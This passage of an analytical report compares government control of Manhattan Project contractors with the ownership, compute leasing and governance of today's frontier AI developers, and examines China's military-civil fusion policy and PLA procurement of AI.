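Other contractors took ordinary fees. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the engineering firm Stone & Webster designed and built Y-12, a plant that used giant magnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. An early version of its contract set a fixed fee of $2.9 million on an estimated cost of $346 million, according to the Department of Energy (2012). The fee was less than one percent of the estimated cost, and the firm could not increase it by spending more.

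Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera company Kodak, operated Y-12. It had a say in the design and chose a simpler layout for the plant's second stage because it would be easier to maintain. But Groves set the timetable. In January 1943 he stunned the contractors by demanding that the first group of separation tanks start by July, while engineers were still changing the tanks' design. Gosling recounts that when the magnets failed that December, Groves arrived and shut the equipment down.

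The government also decided when the work would stop. On 26 December 1946 it told Tennessee Eastman to cut back Y-12. The company's works manager told employees in a notice reprinted by the Department of Energy that this was the government's decision, not the company's. In May 1947, a Union Carbide subsidiary took over the plant.

Union Carbide already ran K-25, the other large uranium plant at Oak Ridge, which another firm, Kellex, had designed. The plant pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. In late 1943 Kellex found a better barrier than the one a factory in Illinois was about to mass-produce. Only Groves could scrap equipment the government had just paid for, so Kellex asked him to strip the factory and refit it for the new design, and he agreed.

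The University of California held the operating contract for Los Alamos, but it had a smaller role there than DuPont had at Hanford. Groves approved the site and picked the director, Robert Oppenheimer, and soldiers guarded the gates. The university employed the staff and bought supplies. The term "operator" obscures how different the two roles were, since DuPont's own organization ran a factory, while the university mostly provided its name and business office to a laboratory that the government had assembled.

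### The money and the people

Gosling's total of about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war" probably covers a longer period. Statista gives $2.19 billion for August 1942 to the end of 1946. The site accounts in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* come to about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, calculates each site's share from the same accounts.

| Spending to 31 December 1945 | Millions of dollars | Share |
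|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all plants | 1,188 | 63% |
| of which K-25 | 512 | 27% |
| of which Y-12 | 478 | 25% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |

Private industry played more than a supporting part in the Manhattan Project. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, where companies built and ran factories. The laboratory that designed the bomb received 4 percent.

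The workforce was divided just as unevenly. It peaked at nearly 130,000 people in mid-1944, of whom a couple of thousand at most worked at Los Alamos. DuPont hired more than 50,000 workers for Hanford. Union Carbide was short of men, so it trained women, many of them just out of high school, to operate K-25.

These workers could quit, and many did once the war ended. A chart in Restricted Data (2013) shows the workforce falling by more than 10,000 at that point, then declining through most of 1946. Unlike the Soviet authorities, who did not let freed prisoners go home, the Americans let these workers leave and relied for secrecy on most of them never having known what they were making.

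### Getting ahead of other buyers

In wartime America, as in the Soviet Union, a buyer with money could not always get steel or a pump. The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942, decided whose orders came first. The Manhattan District (1947) describes the system in its official history.

Each war program had a priority rating, and manufacturers had to accept any rated order and schedule it according to its rating. AAA was the highest, followed by AA-1, AA-2 and so on. The Manhattan District's basic rating began at AA-3 in July 1942, then rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 in July 1944. Officials privately called the project the most urgent in the country, but they kept its early basic ratings in line with those of other war construction because higher ones would have attracted attention.

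The District could get around this from 26 September 1942, nine days after Groves took command, when it gained the authority to assign AAA ratings to particular orders. If DuPont ordered a pump under the project's ordinary rating, for example, and the manufacturer could not deliver it in time, the District could upgrade that one order. When urgent orders competed for the same factory's capacity, the Board issued a written directive, which could move an order forward or divert goods already in production for someone else. The District obtained hundreds of these directives.

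The Manhattan District also received allotments of steel, copper and aluminum, even though its forecasts of its needs were often wrong. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent almost 15,000 tons of silver to wind the magnets at Y-12. In May 1944 the War Department and the War Manpower Commission put the District's labor needs above those of every other activity.

The priority ratings bound companies that had never agreed to work on a bomb and did not know about it. DuPont could negotiate its terms for months, but a valve maker that received a AAA order could not. Most of the legal compulsion in the American project therefore fell on suppliers, whose factories the government did not own. This compulsion was much milder than the Soviet version. American suppliers got paid, and the rules were also meant to limit the damage to other war programs, whereas the Special Committee ignored ministers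 who complained about damage to their own programs.

The Americans also had an easier time with uranium, because they could buy it from a private owner. Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive, had shipped about 1,250 tons of rich Congolese ore to New York to keep it from the Germans, and it was stored in a warehouse on Staten Island. The day after Groves's appointment, his deputy Kenneth Nichols visited Sengier and bought all of it, along with another 3,000 tons from the mine in the Congo. Soviet officials later struggled to get ore using prisoners and donkeys.

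Groves acted before he had full legal authority to do so. Nichols recalled in an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Groves did not formally receive the secretary of war's full contracting powers until April 1944, almost two years into the project.

### From wartime contracts to the 1946 Act

Much of the government's control over its contractors depended on the war. The priority system was temporary, the contracts would run out, and no law stopped a company from building its own reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned the main terms of the wartime contracts into rules for everyone and put five civilian commissioners in charge of the system.

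The government had taken possession of all the plutonium DuPont made, and the Act made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, whoever produced it. The Commission also became the sole owner of the plants that could make such material, apart from research equipment too small to produce enough for a bomb. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to sell the ore, and the Commission was in practice the only customer.

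DuPont had given up its patent rights by agreement. Congress now barred patents on any invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It revoked existing patents of this kind and promised their owners compensation. The Commission made the weapons, and the president decided how many the armed forces would receive.

The Act's most unusual provision created a category of information called restricted data, which covered the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and its use to generate power. All such information was secret unless the Commission released it, even if no official had classified it, so people came to call it "born secret". Wartime secrecy had bound those who joined the project, but the new rule also applied to people who had never worked for the government. Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the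 United States could face the death penalty.

The senators who drafted the Act wanted to reconcile the government's monopoly with "our traditional free enterprise system", so they let the Commission hire companies to run its plants. In *Economy in Government Contracting*, James Ramey, himself a commissioner, quotes that phrase from the senators' report. When he wrote, in about 1964, some 135,000 people worked in the program, and only about 7,000 of them were Commission employees.

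Ramey says that the Commission was responsible for "what" and the contractor for "how". The Commission set the goals and the budget. It approved most subcontracts above $10,000 and salaries above $25,000, and its staff worked beside the contractors' managers at each site. Ramey compares the relationship to that of a board of directors and a manager, rather than a buyer and a seller.

Ramey concedes that the system had a weakness, since a contractor that gets all its costs back makes no extra profit by cutting them. The Commission tried to replace the profit motive with rivalry by comparing General Electric's plutonium costs with DuPont's. Ramey also argues that fixed fees gave companies no reason to skimp on safety, but he was defending his own agency, and the argument is only partly convincing. A contractor with a fixed fee makes no extra money by skimping on safety, but it may still do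 so to meet a production target.

### The two projects side by side

Asking the same questions of both countries shows where private industry made a difference. The American answers cover the years up to 1954.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the assets? | The government owned the plants and their output; suppliers owned their factories | The state owned all of them |
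| Who operated them? | Companies and universities under contract | State plants and laboratories under the First Main Directorate |
| Who allocated the output? | Groves during the war, then the Commission and the president | The Special Committee, with Stalin's approval |
| Who had release authority? | The president, explicitly from 10 August 1945 | Stalin |
| Could an operator leave? | Yes, as DuPont did | Only with permission, as when Stalin let Kapitsa go |

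The clearest difference between the two programs was who operated the plants. An American company could refuse a contract, insist on its own pay scales and leave when its contract ended. But neither the company nor the director of a Soviet plant could decide where the plutonium went. The American government could do without DuPont because General Electric was willing to replace it, much as Stalin could do without Kapitsa. Both governments still needed some companies or scientists with such skills, so they offered good terms to people they might have preferred to command.

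Private contractors ran the plants, but the state kept its monopoly because the contractors had no basis for competing with it. The government owned the Hanford reactors and had paid for everything there, so DuPont could not take the reactors with it if it left and had no investment to recover. It also could not sell plutonium to anyone but the government. A company that disliked the government's orders could do little except resign.

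Wartime patriotism certainly helped to recruit DuPont, whose managers wanted neither the work nor the money. But the same arrangement held for years after the war with companies that did take fees, so wartime patriotism alone probably doesn't explain the contractors' obedience. It is harder to separate the effects of government ownership from those of the law, because from 1946 it was a crime to do privately what the contractors did for the state. Ownership let the government replace an operator without losing the plant, while the law prevented the departing operator from building another.

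### When private owners came in

By the early 1950s, electric utilities and equipment makers wanted to build reactors for power, and the government wanted them to put up some of the money. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 changed the system by letting companies own reactors under a license from the Commission. It also limited the ban on patents to inventions useful only in weapons, and let companies apply for access to restricted data they needed for civilian work.

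The government gave up the fuel more slowly. At first it still owned all enriched uranium and plutonium and leased fuel to the reactor owners. Congress allowed private ownership, again under license, in 1964. Enriching uranium remained a government business until 1998, when the government sold its enrichment company to investors. Even then, the company leased its plants from the Department of Energy.

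Utilities were investing their own money in reactors, but they also wanted protection from liability and would not build without it. Private insurers would cover a reactor accident only up to $60 million, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million of government cover for each accident. DuPont had asked for much the same protection in 1942, when it had no money of its own at stake.

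A utility that owned a reactor chose its own staff and sold electricity to ordinary customers. Government regulators could refuse it a license, attach conditions to one or order the reactor to shut down, and the utility could transfer its fuel only to someone else with permission to hold it. The government was no longer the owner or the only customer, but it kept strong control over what the owner could do. It did not extend this arrangement to weapons. The Department of Energy still owns the main American nuclear weapons plants, and contractors run them.

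## Who holds frontier AI, and what would a state have to take over?

DuPont ran a plant at Hanford, but the government owned both the plant and the plutonium it produced. Anthropic's position is nearly the reverse. It owns the weights of its Claude models but rents most of its computing infrastructure from other companies. A government that wanted to take over frontier AI would first have to decide which companies' property to take.

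### A developer that rents its plant

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment. By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other firms construct the buildings, buy the chips, and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

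Anthropic's largest cloud providers, Google and Amazon, also compete with it by selling their own AI models. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud providers might put their own computing needs first. It also relies on them to reach many of its customers. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude on their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts.

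Anthropic has tried to avoid depending on any single supplier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that shifts work among four families of chips, and deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX. The company has also started leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated data centers, though partners still secure the land and power and run the buildings.

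Published totals for these commitments range from about $540 billion to $900 billion. The categories in Anthropic's filings overlap, and the company kept signing new deals as reporters compiled the totals.

### Shares without votes

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, by Lichtenberg's reading of the final prospectus, and neither has a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who does:

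- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote.
- Everyone with ordinary shares, including the public, divides the other 49.9 percent.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board through separate rights.

The trust elects four of the seven members of Anthropic's board, and the general vote decides the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees choose their own successors. A government that bought every ordinary share therefore could not elect one director against the founders' wishes. Buying out Amazon and Google would not help much either, because the votes their shares generally gain when an outsider buys them come out of the same 49.9 percent of the vote.

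Buying the shares would be expensive and would not give a state control. Anthropic's November share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, nearly forty times the cost of the whole Manhattan District in today's prices, and that valuation doesn't include the data centers. To gain control, a state would need the cooperation of the founders and trustees, or a law that overrode them.

Suppliers also have contractual rights that do not depend on their shares. For instance, they can set conditions on when Anthropic may draw the financing they have promised, or act if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

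### OpenAI and Google

Control of OpenAI is more concentrated. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the Foundation had this power with only 26 percent of the shares, while Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Later funding rounds have changed the shareholdings. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had invested $64.6 billion by November 2026 and held about 13 percent, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

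OpenAI also rents on a huge scale. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists about $300 billion of contracts with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. These are face values from a market-news tracker, and OpenAI has not published most of its cancellation terms, so it may have to pay much less. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder, is also leasing it a campus through its energy company. The campus's 10 gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

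Cloud providers also depend on the AI companies that rent their computing power. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of the total. If a government seized OpenAI and stopped paying Microsoft, it would damage Microsoft as well.

Google does under one parent company, Alphabet, what Anthropic and OpenAI split with their suppliers. It trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips, owns data centers and sells to the public. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. A state that took over Alphabet would get both the model weights and the data centers, along with a search engine, an email service and the machines on which Anthropic runs part of its business.

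None of these companies makes its own advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD design many of them, and Google and Amazon design others, but all four rely on outside manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan.

### China's platforms and start-ups

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei each develop models and have large computing resources, so they resemble Google more than Anthropic. None is a state company. Alibaba and Tencent are publicly traded. ByteDance is private, and foreign investors own much of it, although a state-linked fund took 1 percent of its main Chinese subsidiary and a board seat in 2021. Huawei's employees own it through a trade union, at least on paper. The state does own part of the country's computing infrastructure, because the three big telecom carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) are state companies with their own data centers.

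DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are younger and much smaller, and they depend on the larger companies for money and often for compute. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) found that Tencent had invested in all four, directly or through other vehicles. WireScreen, which sells data on corporate ownership, traced these holdings on 6 August 2026.

| Company | Founders' position | Government bodies | Large tech investors |
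|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% of the Chinese company | 0.28% | Tencent, reportedly without a vote |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% of the Chinese company | 18.1% | Tencent and Alibaba |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 72.1% of votes when it listed | No figure given | Alibaba, 12.6%; Tencent |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Tencent, Ant and Meituan |

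Most of these are "look-through" figures. Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of a company and a city government put up 30 percent of the fund's money. The city does not appear on the company's share register, but a look-through calculation multiplies the two percentages and gives it 6 percent. Moonshot's Chinese company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships back to their investors and found eighteen government bodies, with stakes ranging from 7.4 percent for the national pension fund to 0.1 percent for district offices.

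A look-through share measures who would gain if the company did well, which can be quite different from who controls it. An investor in a fund usually lets the fund's manager vote. Moonshot's 18.1 percent is also split among bodies that answer to different levels of government and may never have discussed the company with one another. At DeepSeek, by contrast, a national AI fund holds only 0.28 percent, but on the reported terms of the June 2026 funding round, its stake is the only outside one with voting rights. The commercial investors accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell for five years. The fund could not outvote Liang, but DeepSeek evidently treated it differently from the other investors.

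WireScreen has a commercial reason to present hidden state money as important, because its customers pay it to find owners who are hard to see. Its Zhipu figures are the most reliable, because they come from the company's listing prospectus. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* independently names Tencent and Meituan among Zhipu's investors, and subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba among MiniMax's, which supports the list of investors but not the percentages. The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot are WireScreen's own calculations, and both companies were still private in August, so there was no prospectus to check them against.

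Yang's 51.8 percent of Moonshot and the government's 18.1 percent may not be shares of the whole group. Many Chinese start-ups have an operating company in China and a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands. Foreign investors own their shares through the holding company, but Chinese filings cover only the operating company. Press reports have put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot anywhere from the mid-teens to 36 percent.

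DeepSeek's figures are probably already out of date. By October it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

### Who is paying for the data centers?

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, surveys 13 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three telecom carriers, Zhipu and MiniMax. It projects that Chinese capital spending on AI infrastructure will reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about double the year before. The comparable American figure is around $800 billion, so China is spending a little over a sixth as much. It is not entirely clear which companies the Chinese total covers, because Rhodium credits ByteDance with the largest part of this year's increase but does not name it among the 13.

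Big Chinese and American technology companies used to pay for data centers largely out of profits from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, but those profits no longer cover the cost. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after operating costs and investment in 2025, then had a shortfall of 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together had $191 billion left in 2025 and $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

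The five American companies have filled the gap with debt, raising $163 billion net of repayments in the first half of 2026, mainly by selling long-term bonds. Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales and have not yet turned to the bond market. A takeover in the United States would therefore alarm bondholders as well as shareholders. In China it would matter more to the banks, and the state already owns the largest ones.

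Rhodium expects even a more aggressive Chinese state investment program to concentrate on chips rather than on the companies that develop frontier models. But ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds in Chinese AI. Both can be true, because a state fund can lead a start-up's funding round for a small fraction of what a chip factory costs.

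### Measured against the Manhattan Project

To compare the Manhattan District's costs with present spending, it helps to ask what share of the American economy each project took.

| | Manhattan District, 1942–1945 | US data centers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.89 billion | About $800 billion |
| US output over the same period | About $820 billion in four years | About $32 trillion in one year |
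| Share of output | 0.23% | 2.5% |

On these figures, the data centers take about eleven times as large a share of the economy as the bomb did. Both output figures are gross domestic product in the prices of the time, and the 2026 figure is an estimate because the year is not over. If the true figure is a trillion dollars higher or lower, the data centers' share is still between 2.4 and 2.6 percent.

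Other assumptions affect the comparison more. Spending on the bomb was concentrated in the middle of the war, so a four-year average understates the peak. Even if the Manhattan District had spent every dollar in 1944, it would have used only about 0.8 percent of that year's output. The $800 billion includes data centers that also do ordinary computing, and some of it may pay for buildings abroad or imported chips. If only half of it went to AI in the United States, the share of output would still be more than five times the Manhattan District's four-year average.

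China's smaller program also takes up a larger share of the national economy than the bomb did. Its 932 billion yuan is roughly 0.6 percent of an economy of about 145 trillion yuan.

The comparison measures the burden on the economy, not effort or urgency. The Manhattan District had to compete with a world war for workers and copper, while data center builders mostly compete with other businesses. But the burden is the relevant measure for a government considering a takeover. Groves could hide his spending inside a war budget. American data centers cost nearly as much in a year as the country's armed forces, and a state that drove away private money would have to replace it through taxes or borrowing, or build less.

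### What seizure would transfer

No government has yet seized a frontier AI developer, so the contracts and ownership arrangements are the best guide to what one would get. For a company like Anthropic, the list would look something like this:

| Asset | Would it come with the company? |
|---|---|
| Weights, code and unreleased models | Yes |
| Cash | Yes |
| Data centers and chips | Mostly no, because other companies own them |
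| Contracts with suppliers | Probably, but along with the bills |
| Staff | Only those who chose to stay |
| Customers | Only those who chose to stay |

The weights would be the easiest thing to take, since officials could copy them without moving any equipment. But they would lose value quickly as newer models appeared, and the state would then need people who could train a successor. It would need engineers just to keep the present model running, because a service like Claude depends on software such as the system Anthropic spent years building to spread work across different chips.

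A government would face an awkward choice over the data centers. It could seize only the developer and rent computing capacity from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which would leave the data centers in private hands. It could seize the data centers too, but then it would be responsible for the banks, hospitals and shops that run their ordinary business on the same clouds. Or it could leave the cloud providers in place and pay them to do the government's work. This would be much like the arrangement at Hanford, except that the contractors would own the facilities.

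Money would not be a problem at first. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale, by Zinner's account, and about $70.7 billion of its roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The rest would be harder to pay. Anthropic has been paying for compute out of sales, which brought in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.6 billion on compute. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn points out. Foreign companies in particular might not want to send their documents to a service owned by the US government, and many could switch to a competitor through the cloud account they already use.

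Some supplier financing could also disappear. Google still has $10 billion to lend, subject to conditions, and AMD has agreed to buy up to $2.5 billion more of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips arrive. A government-owned company would have no stock to sell to AMD, and the government would presumably have to pay for the chips itself.

Staff are the hardest part to predict. Shares make up much of the pay in this industry. In Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, a venture investor said DeepSeek was raising money partly to offer shares to employees whom competitors might otherwise hire. Nationalization would remove that incentive unless the state found a substitute. The Manhattan District kept DuPont's engineers by leaving them on company pay, and the country had no other reactor project for them to join. An AI researcher who disliked working for the state could resign and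 join another developer the same week. If the state had taken over every domestic developer, there would still be jobs abroad.

A Chinese takeover would face different limits. If Beijing seized a start-up's operating company, it would get the licenses, the employees and the revenue in China, but the holding company abroad and any money there would be harder to reach. It might also gain less from seizing the weights than Washington would, because Chinese developers have made open-weight models central to their business abroad and the state can already download many of their best models.

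*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models but behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly by buying Nvidia chips when Washington permits it and by obtaining advanced chips through third countries. Alibaba also has data centers overseas. These arrangements depend on foreign governments and sellers being willing to treat the companies as ordinary businesses. Rhodium already expects that worsening relations with the United States could cut off some of this supply, and if the Chinese state openly seized the companies, Washington would have a strong reason to cut it off.

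## How much command does military-civil fusion give Beijing?

Military-civil fusion gives Beijing little power to compel an AI company. The policy is meant to join civilian and defense industry so that the military can draw on civilian technology, and it has helped the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, find new suppliers. But most of Beijing's power to compel AI companies comes from laws, licenses and money that it would have without the policy. Many American analysts think Beijing can already tell companies what to do, and they often cite military-civil fusion. A government with that much control has little reason to seize a company.

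### From Deng to Xi

Military-civil fusion grew out of civil-military integration, which Deng Xiaoping introduced in 1978 to help the civilian economy by encouraging state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and officials under him studied how other countries, including the United States, combined military and civilian strengths (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025).

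Xi Jinping made fusion central to his defense policy, aiming to build an "integrated national strategic system". In November 2013 the Communist Party's leadership called for guiding strong private companies into military research and production. Historically, only state defense companies could compete for most major weapons contracts, and the military usually approached a single supplier. Reforms since 2013 have opened more of this work to private firms, with mixed success. Newcomers still face high barriers, especially in major weapons.

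Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less. Asia Times reports that the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 does not explicitly mention it, though the plan still calls for stronger "integrated national strategies". Beijing may be avoiding the term because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington. The aims look much the same, so the term's absence from the plan is weak evidence of a change in policy.

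### What does a private firm have to do?

McFaul and colleagues describe military-civil fusion mostly as a chance for private companies to sell to the military. Registered suppliers can get subsidies and a better reputation. A small public contract can also lead to invitation-only work, which tends to pay better than the crowded civilian market. A company that never bids gives up these benefits, but the policy does not force it to bid.

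State support comes with firmer obligations. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes a 2025 plan for intellectual property. The plan requires companies in major state projects to contribute their own intellectual property to national pools and take disputes to centralized arbitration. A company can avoid these terms by staying out of such projects, if it can do without the money and contracts.

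Companies have other duties whether or not they want military business. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese company that received a demand for customer data under this law would have little chance of resisting it in court.

The law is less useful for getting a company to build something new. An official can check whether a company has handed over a file, but will find it much harder to tell whether its engineers are doing their best work on a model that may take months to train.

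### Beijing's other levers

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, has required platforms to register their recommendation algorithms since 2022, and it later adapted the system for generative AI. Through registration, officials learn what companies are building and can step in before a product reaches the public. But *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), finds that many of the 2022 rules were too vague to enforce, such as a requirement that platforms "actively transmit positive energy".

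The Communist Party also has members inside companies, and its rules require a Party organization in any workplace with at least three full Party members. The organization can pass on the Party's wishes and report back, but its presence does not show that it chooses the company's products.

Beijing used blunter methods between 2020 and 2022. It halted the payments company Ant Group's public share offering at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. It also opened a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after its New York listing. State bodies took board seats at some technology companies. Beijing could do much of this with antitrust and cybersecurity powers, without a military policy.

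State investment is a less coercive form of influence. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. A 2017 national plan steered this existing system toward AI. Many of the funds belong to provinces and cities that compete to attract companies, so a start-up that dislikes one city's terms may get a better offer from another. The funds' stakes also seldom give the state control of a company.

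The state also influences which chips companies can use. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes procurement mandates and tax breaks that help Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and informal guidance telling state-linked data centers to move away from Nvidia. According to the newsletter AI Central, customs officers were told in January 2026 to block Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington had just cleared for sale to China. Some city governments were already requiring state-owned data centers to buy more than half their chips from domestic makers.

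These restrictions give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, but they can also leave AI developers with worse hardware. If Beijing wants both a domestic chip industry and the best possible models, it has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Beijing tightened its controls on people and foreign deals in 2026. In the spring, it ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. About a month later, the Chinese cabinet issued rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data, as The Financial Express' *China expands curbs on foreign deals tech transfer after Meta Manus block* (2026) reports. The rules took effect on 1 July.

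The new rules cover more than the purchase of a company. They extend export controls to technology that moves abroad as part of an investment, according to *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun. Founders who transfer their know-how to a new foreign subsidiary may therefore need permission. The rules also help provide an express legal basis for stopping Chinese nationals from traveling abroad in technology-export cases, according to *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, from the law firm CMS.

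Most of these powers are better at stopping a company than at directing it. Officials can block a share sale, a chip import or a trip abroad with a single order. To get a company to make something, they depend more on contracts, funding and the company's own ambition.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military?

McFaul and colleagues looked for evidence of fusion in what the PLA buys. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices using keyword searches and language models that sorted the documents, and checked a sample by hand. They counted anything that supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology, from vision models and drones to virtual reality and logistics systems.

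In all, 3,789 organizations appeared as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The study concentrates on the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's if the subsidiary disclosed the connection. It calls companies that report no state ownership "nontraditional vendors".

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Total of published values | Average published value |
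|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

In the study, nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the repeat suppliers and won the most contracts, but state companies received about 63 percent of the money in contracts with published values. The number of state companies and their contract total follow from the study's other figures.

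The state's lead is clearer among the largest suppliers. Eleven of the top fifteen were state companies or research institutions with defense ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. The "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that work closely with the military, together won 114. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-software company iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

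The PLA has many private suppliers, but most of them are small. The nontraditional vendors' published contracts averaged about $415,000 per company over two years. That figure understates their income somewhat, since 22 percent of their contracts had no published value. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and most have much less capital than their state competitors.

Some of the vendors are also less independent than the label suggests. iFlytek Digital belonged to the AI company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the ultimate beneficiaries of its new owners. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, in 2016. The company later took large investments from two provincial-level governments.

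Tengden is nevertheless the study's best example of fusion working as Beijing intended. It sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. Tengden already had experienced aircraft designers and government investors, so its success is weak evidence that an ordinary software start-up could do the same.

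Universities without prominent military links also won contracts with clear military uses. East China Normal University, which an Australian research institute had rated "low risk" for defense ties, won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

The PLA published 1,249 of these procurement notices between May and December 2024, about 20 percent more than the 1,039 it published in the same months of 2023. The study is missing a set of contracts from early 2023, so its data don't allow a full-year comparison.

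The 2,090 notices with prices total $535.5 million, a small sum compared with the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. The study covers only public documents, so it leaves out classified purchases and almost certainly underestimates the total. Secret contracts may also go to different kinds of companies, which would make the mix of suppliers in the public notices misleading.

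The bidding figures overstate how often companies won, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of their recorded bids and state companies won 63 percent, but a small company could have lost dozens of other bids that do not appear in the notices. The similar success rates are therefore weak evidence of open competition.

McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy produced these results. China's private technology sector was growing quickly anyway, and some companies would have looked for military customers without encouragement. The contracts show which companies sold to the PLA, but not whether they felt pressure to sell.

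They also provide little evidence about command over frontier AI. The private companies the study describes at length sell products such as drones, combat simulators, satellite-data software and speech recognition. None is a leading model developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. In October 2026, DeepSeek was raising more than twenty times the total value of the study's priced contracts. On this evidence, the PLA is too small a customer to control such a company through its purchases.

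### Alibaba and Baidu on the Pentagon's list

In June 2026 the US Department of Defense added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, which now has 188 entries, according to Asia Times. Congress required the list in a 2021 law that covers "military-civil fusion contributors" as well as companies that the Chinese military owns. The department can therefore list a company without showing that it takes orders from the Chinese military.

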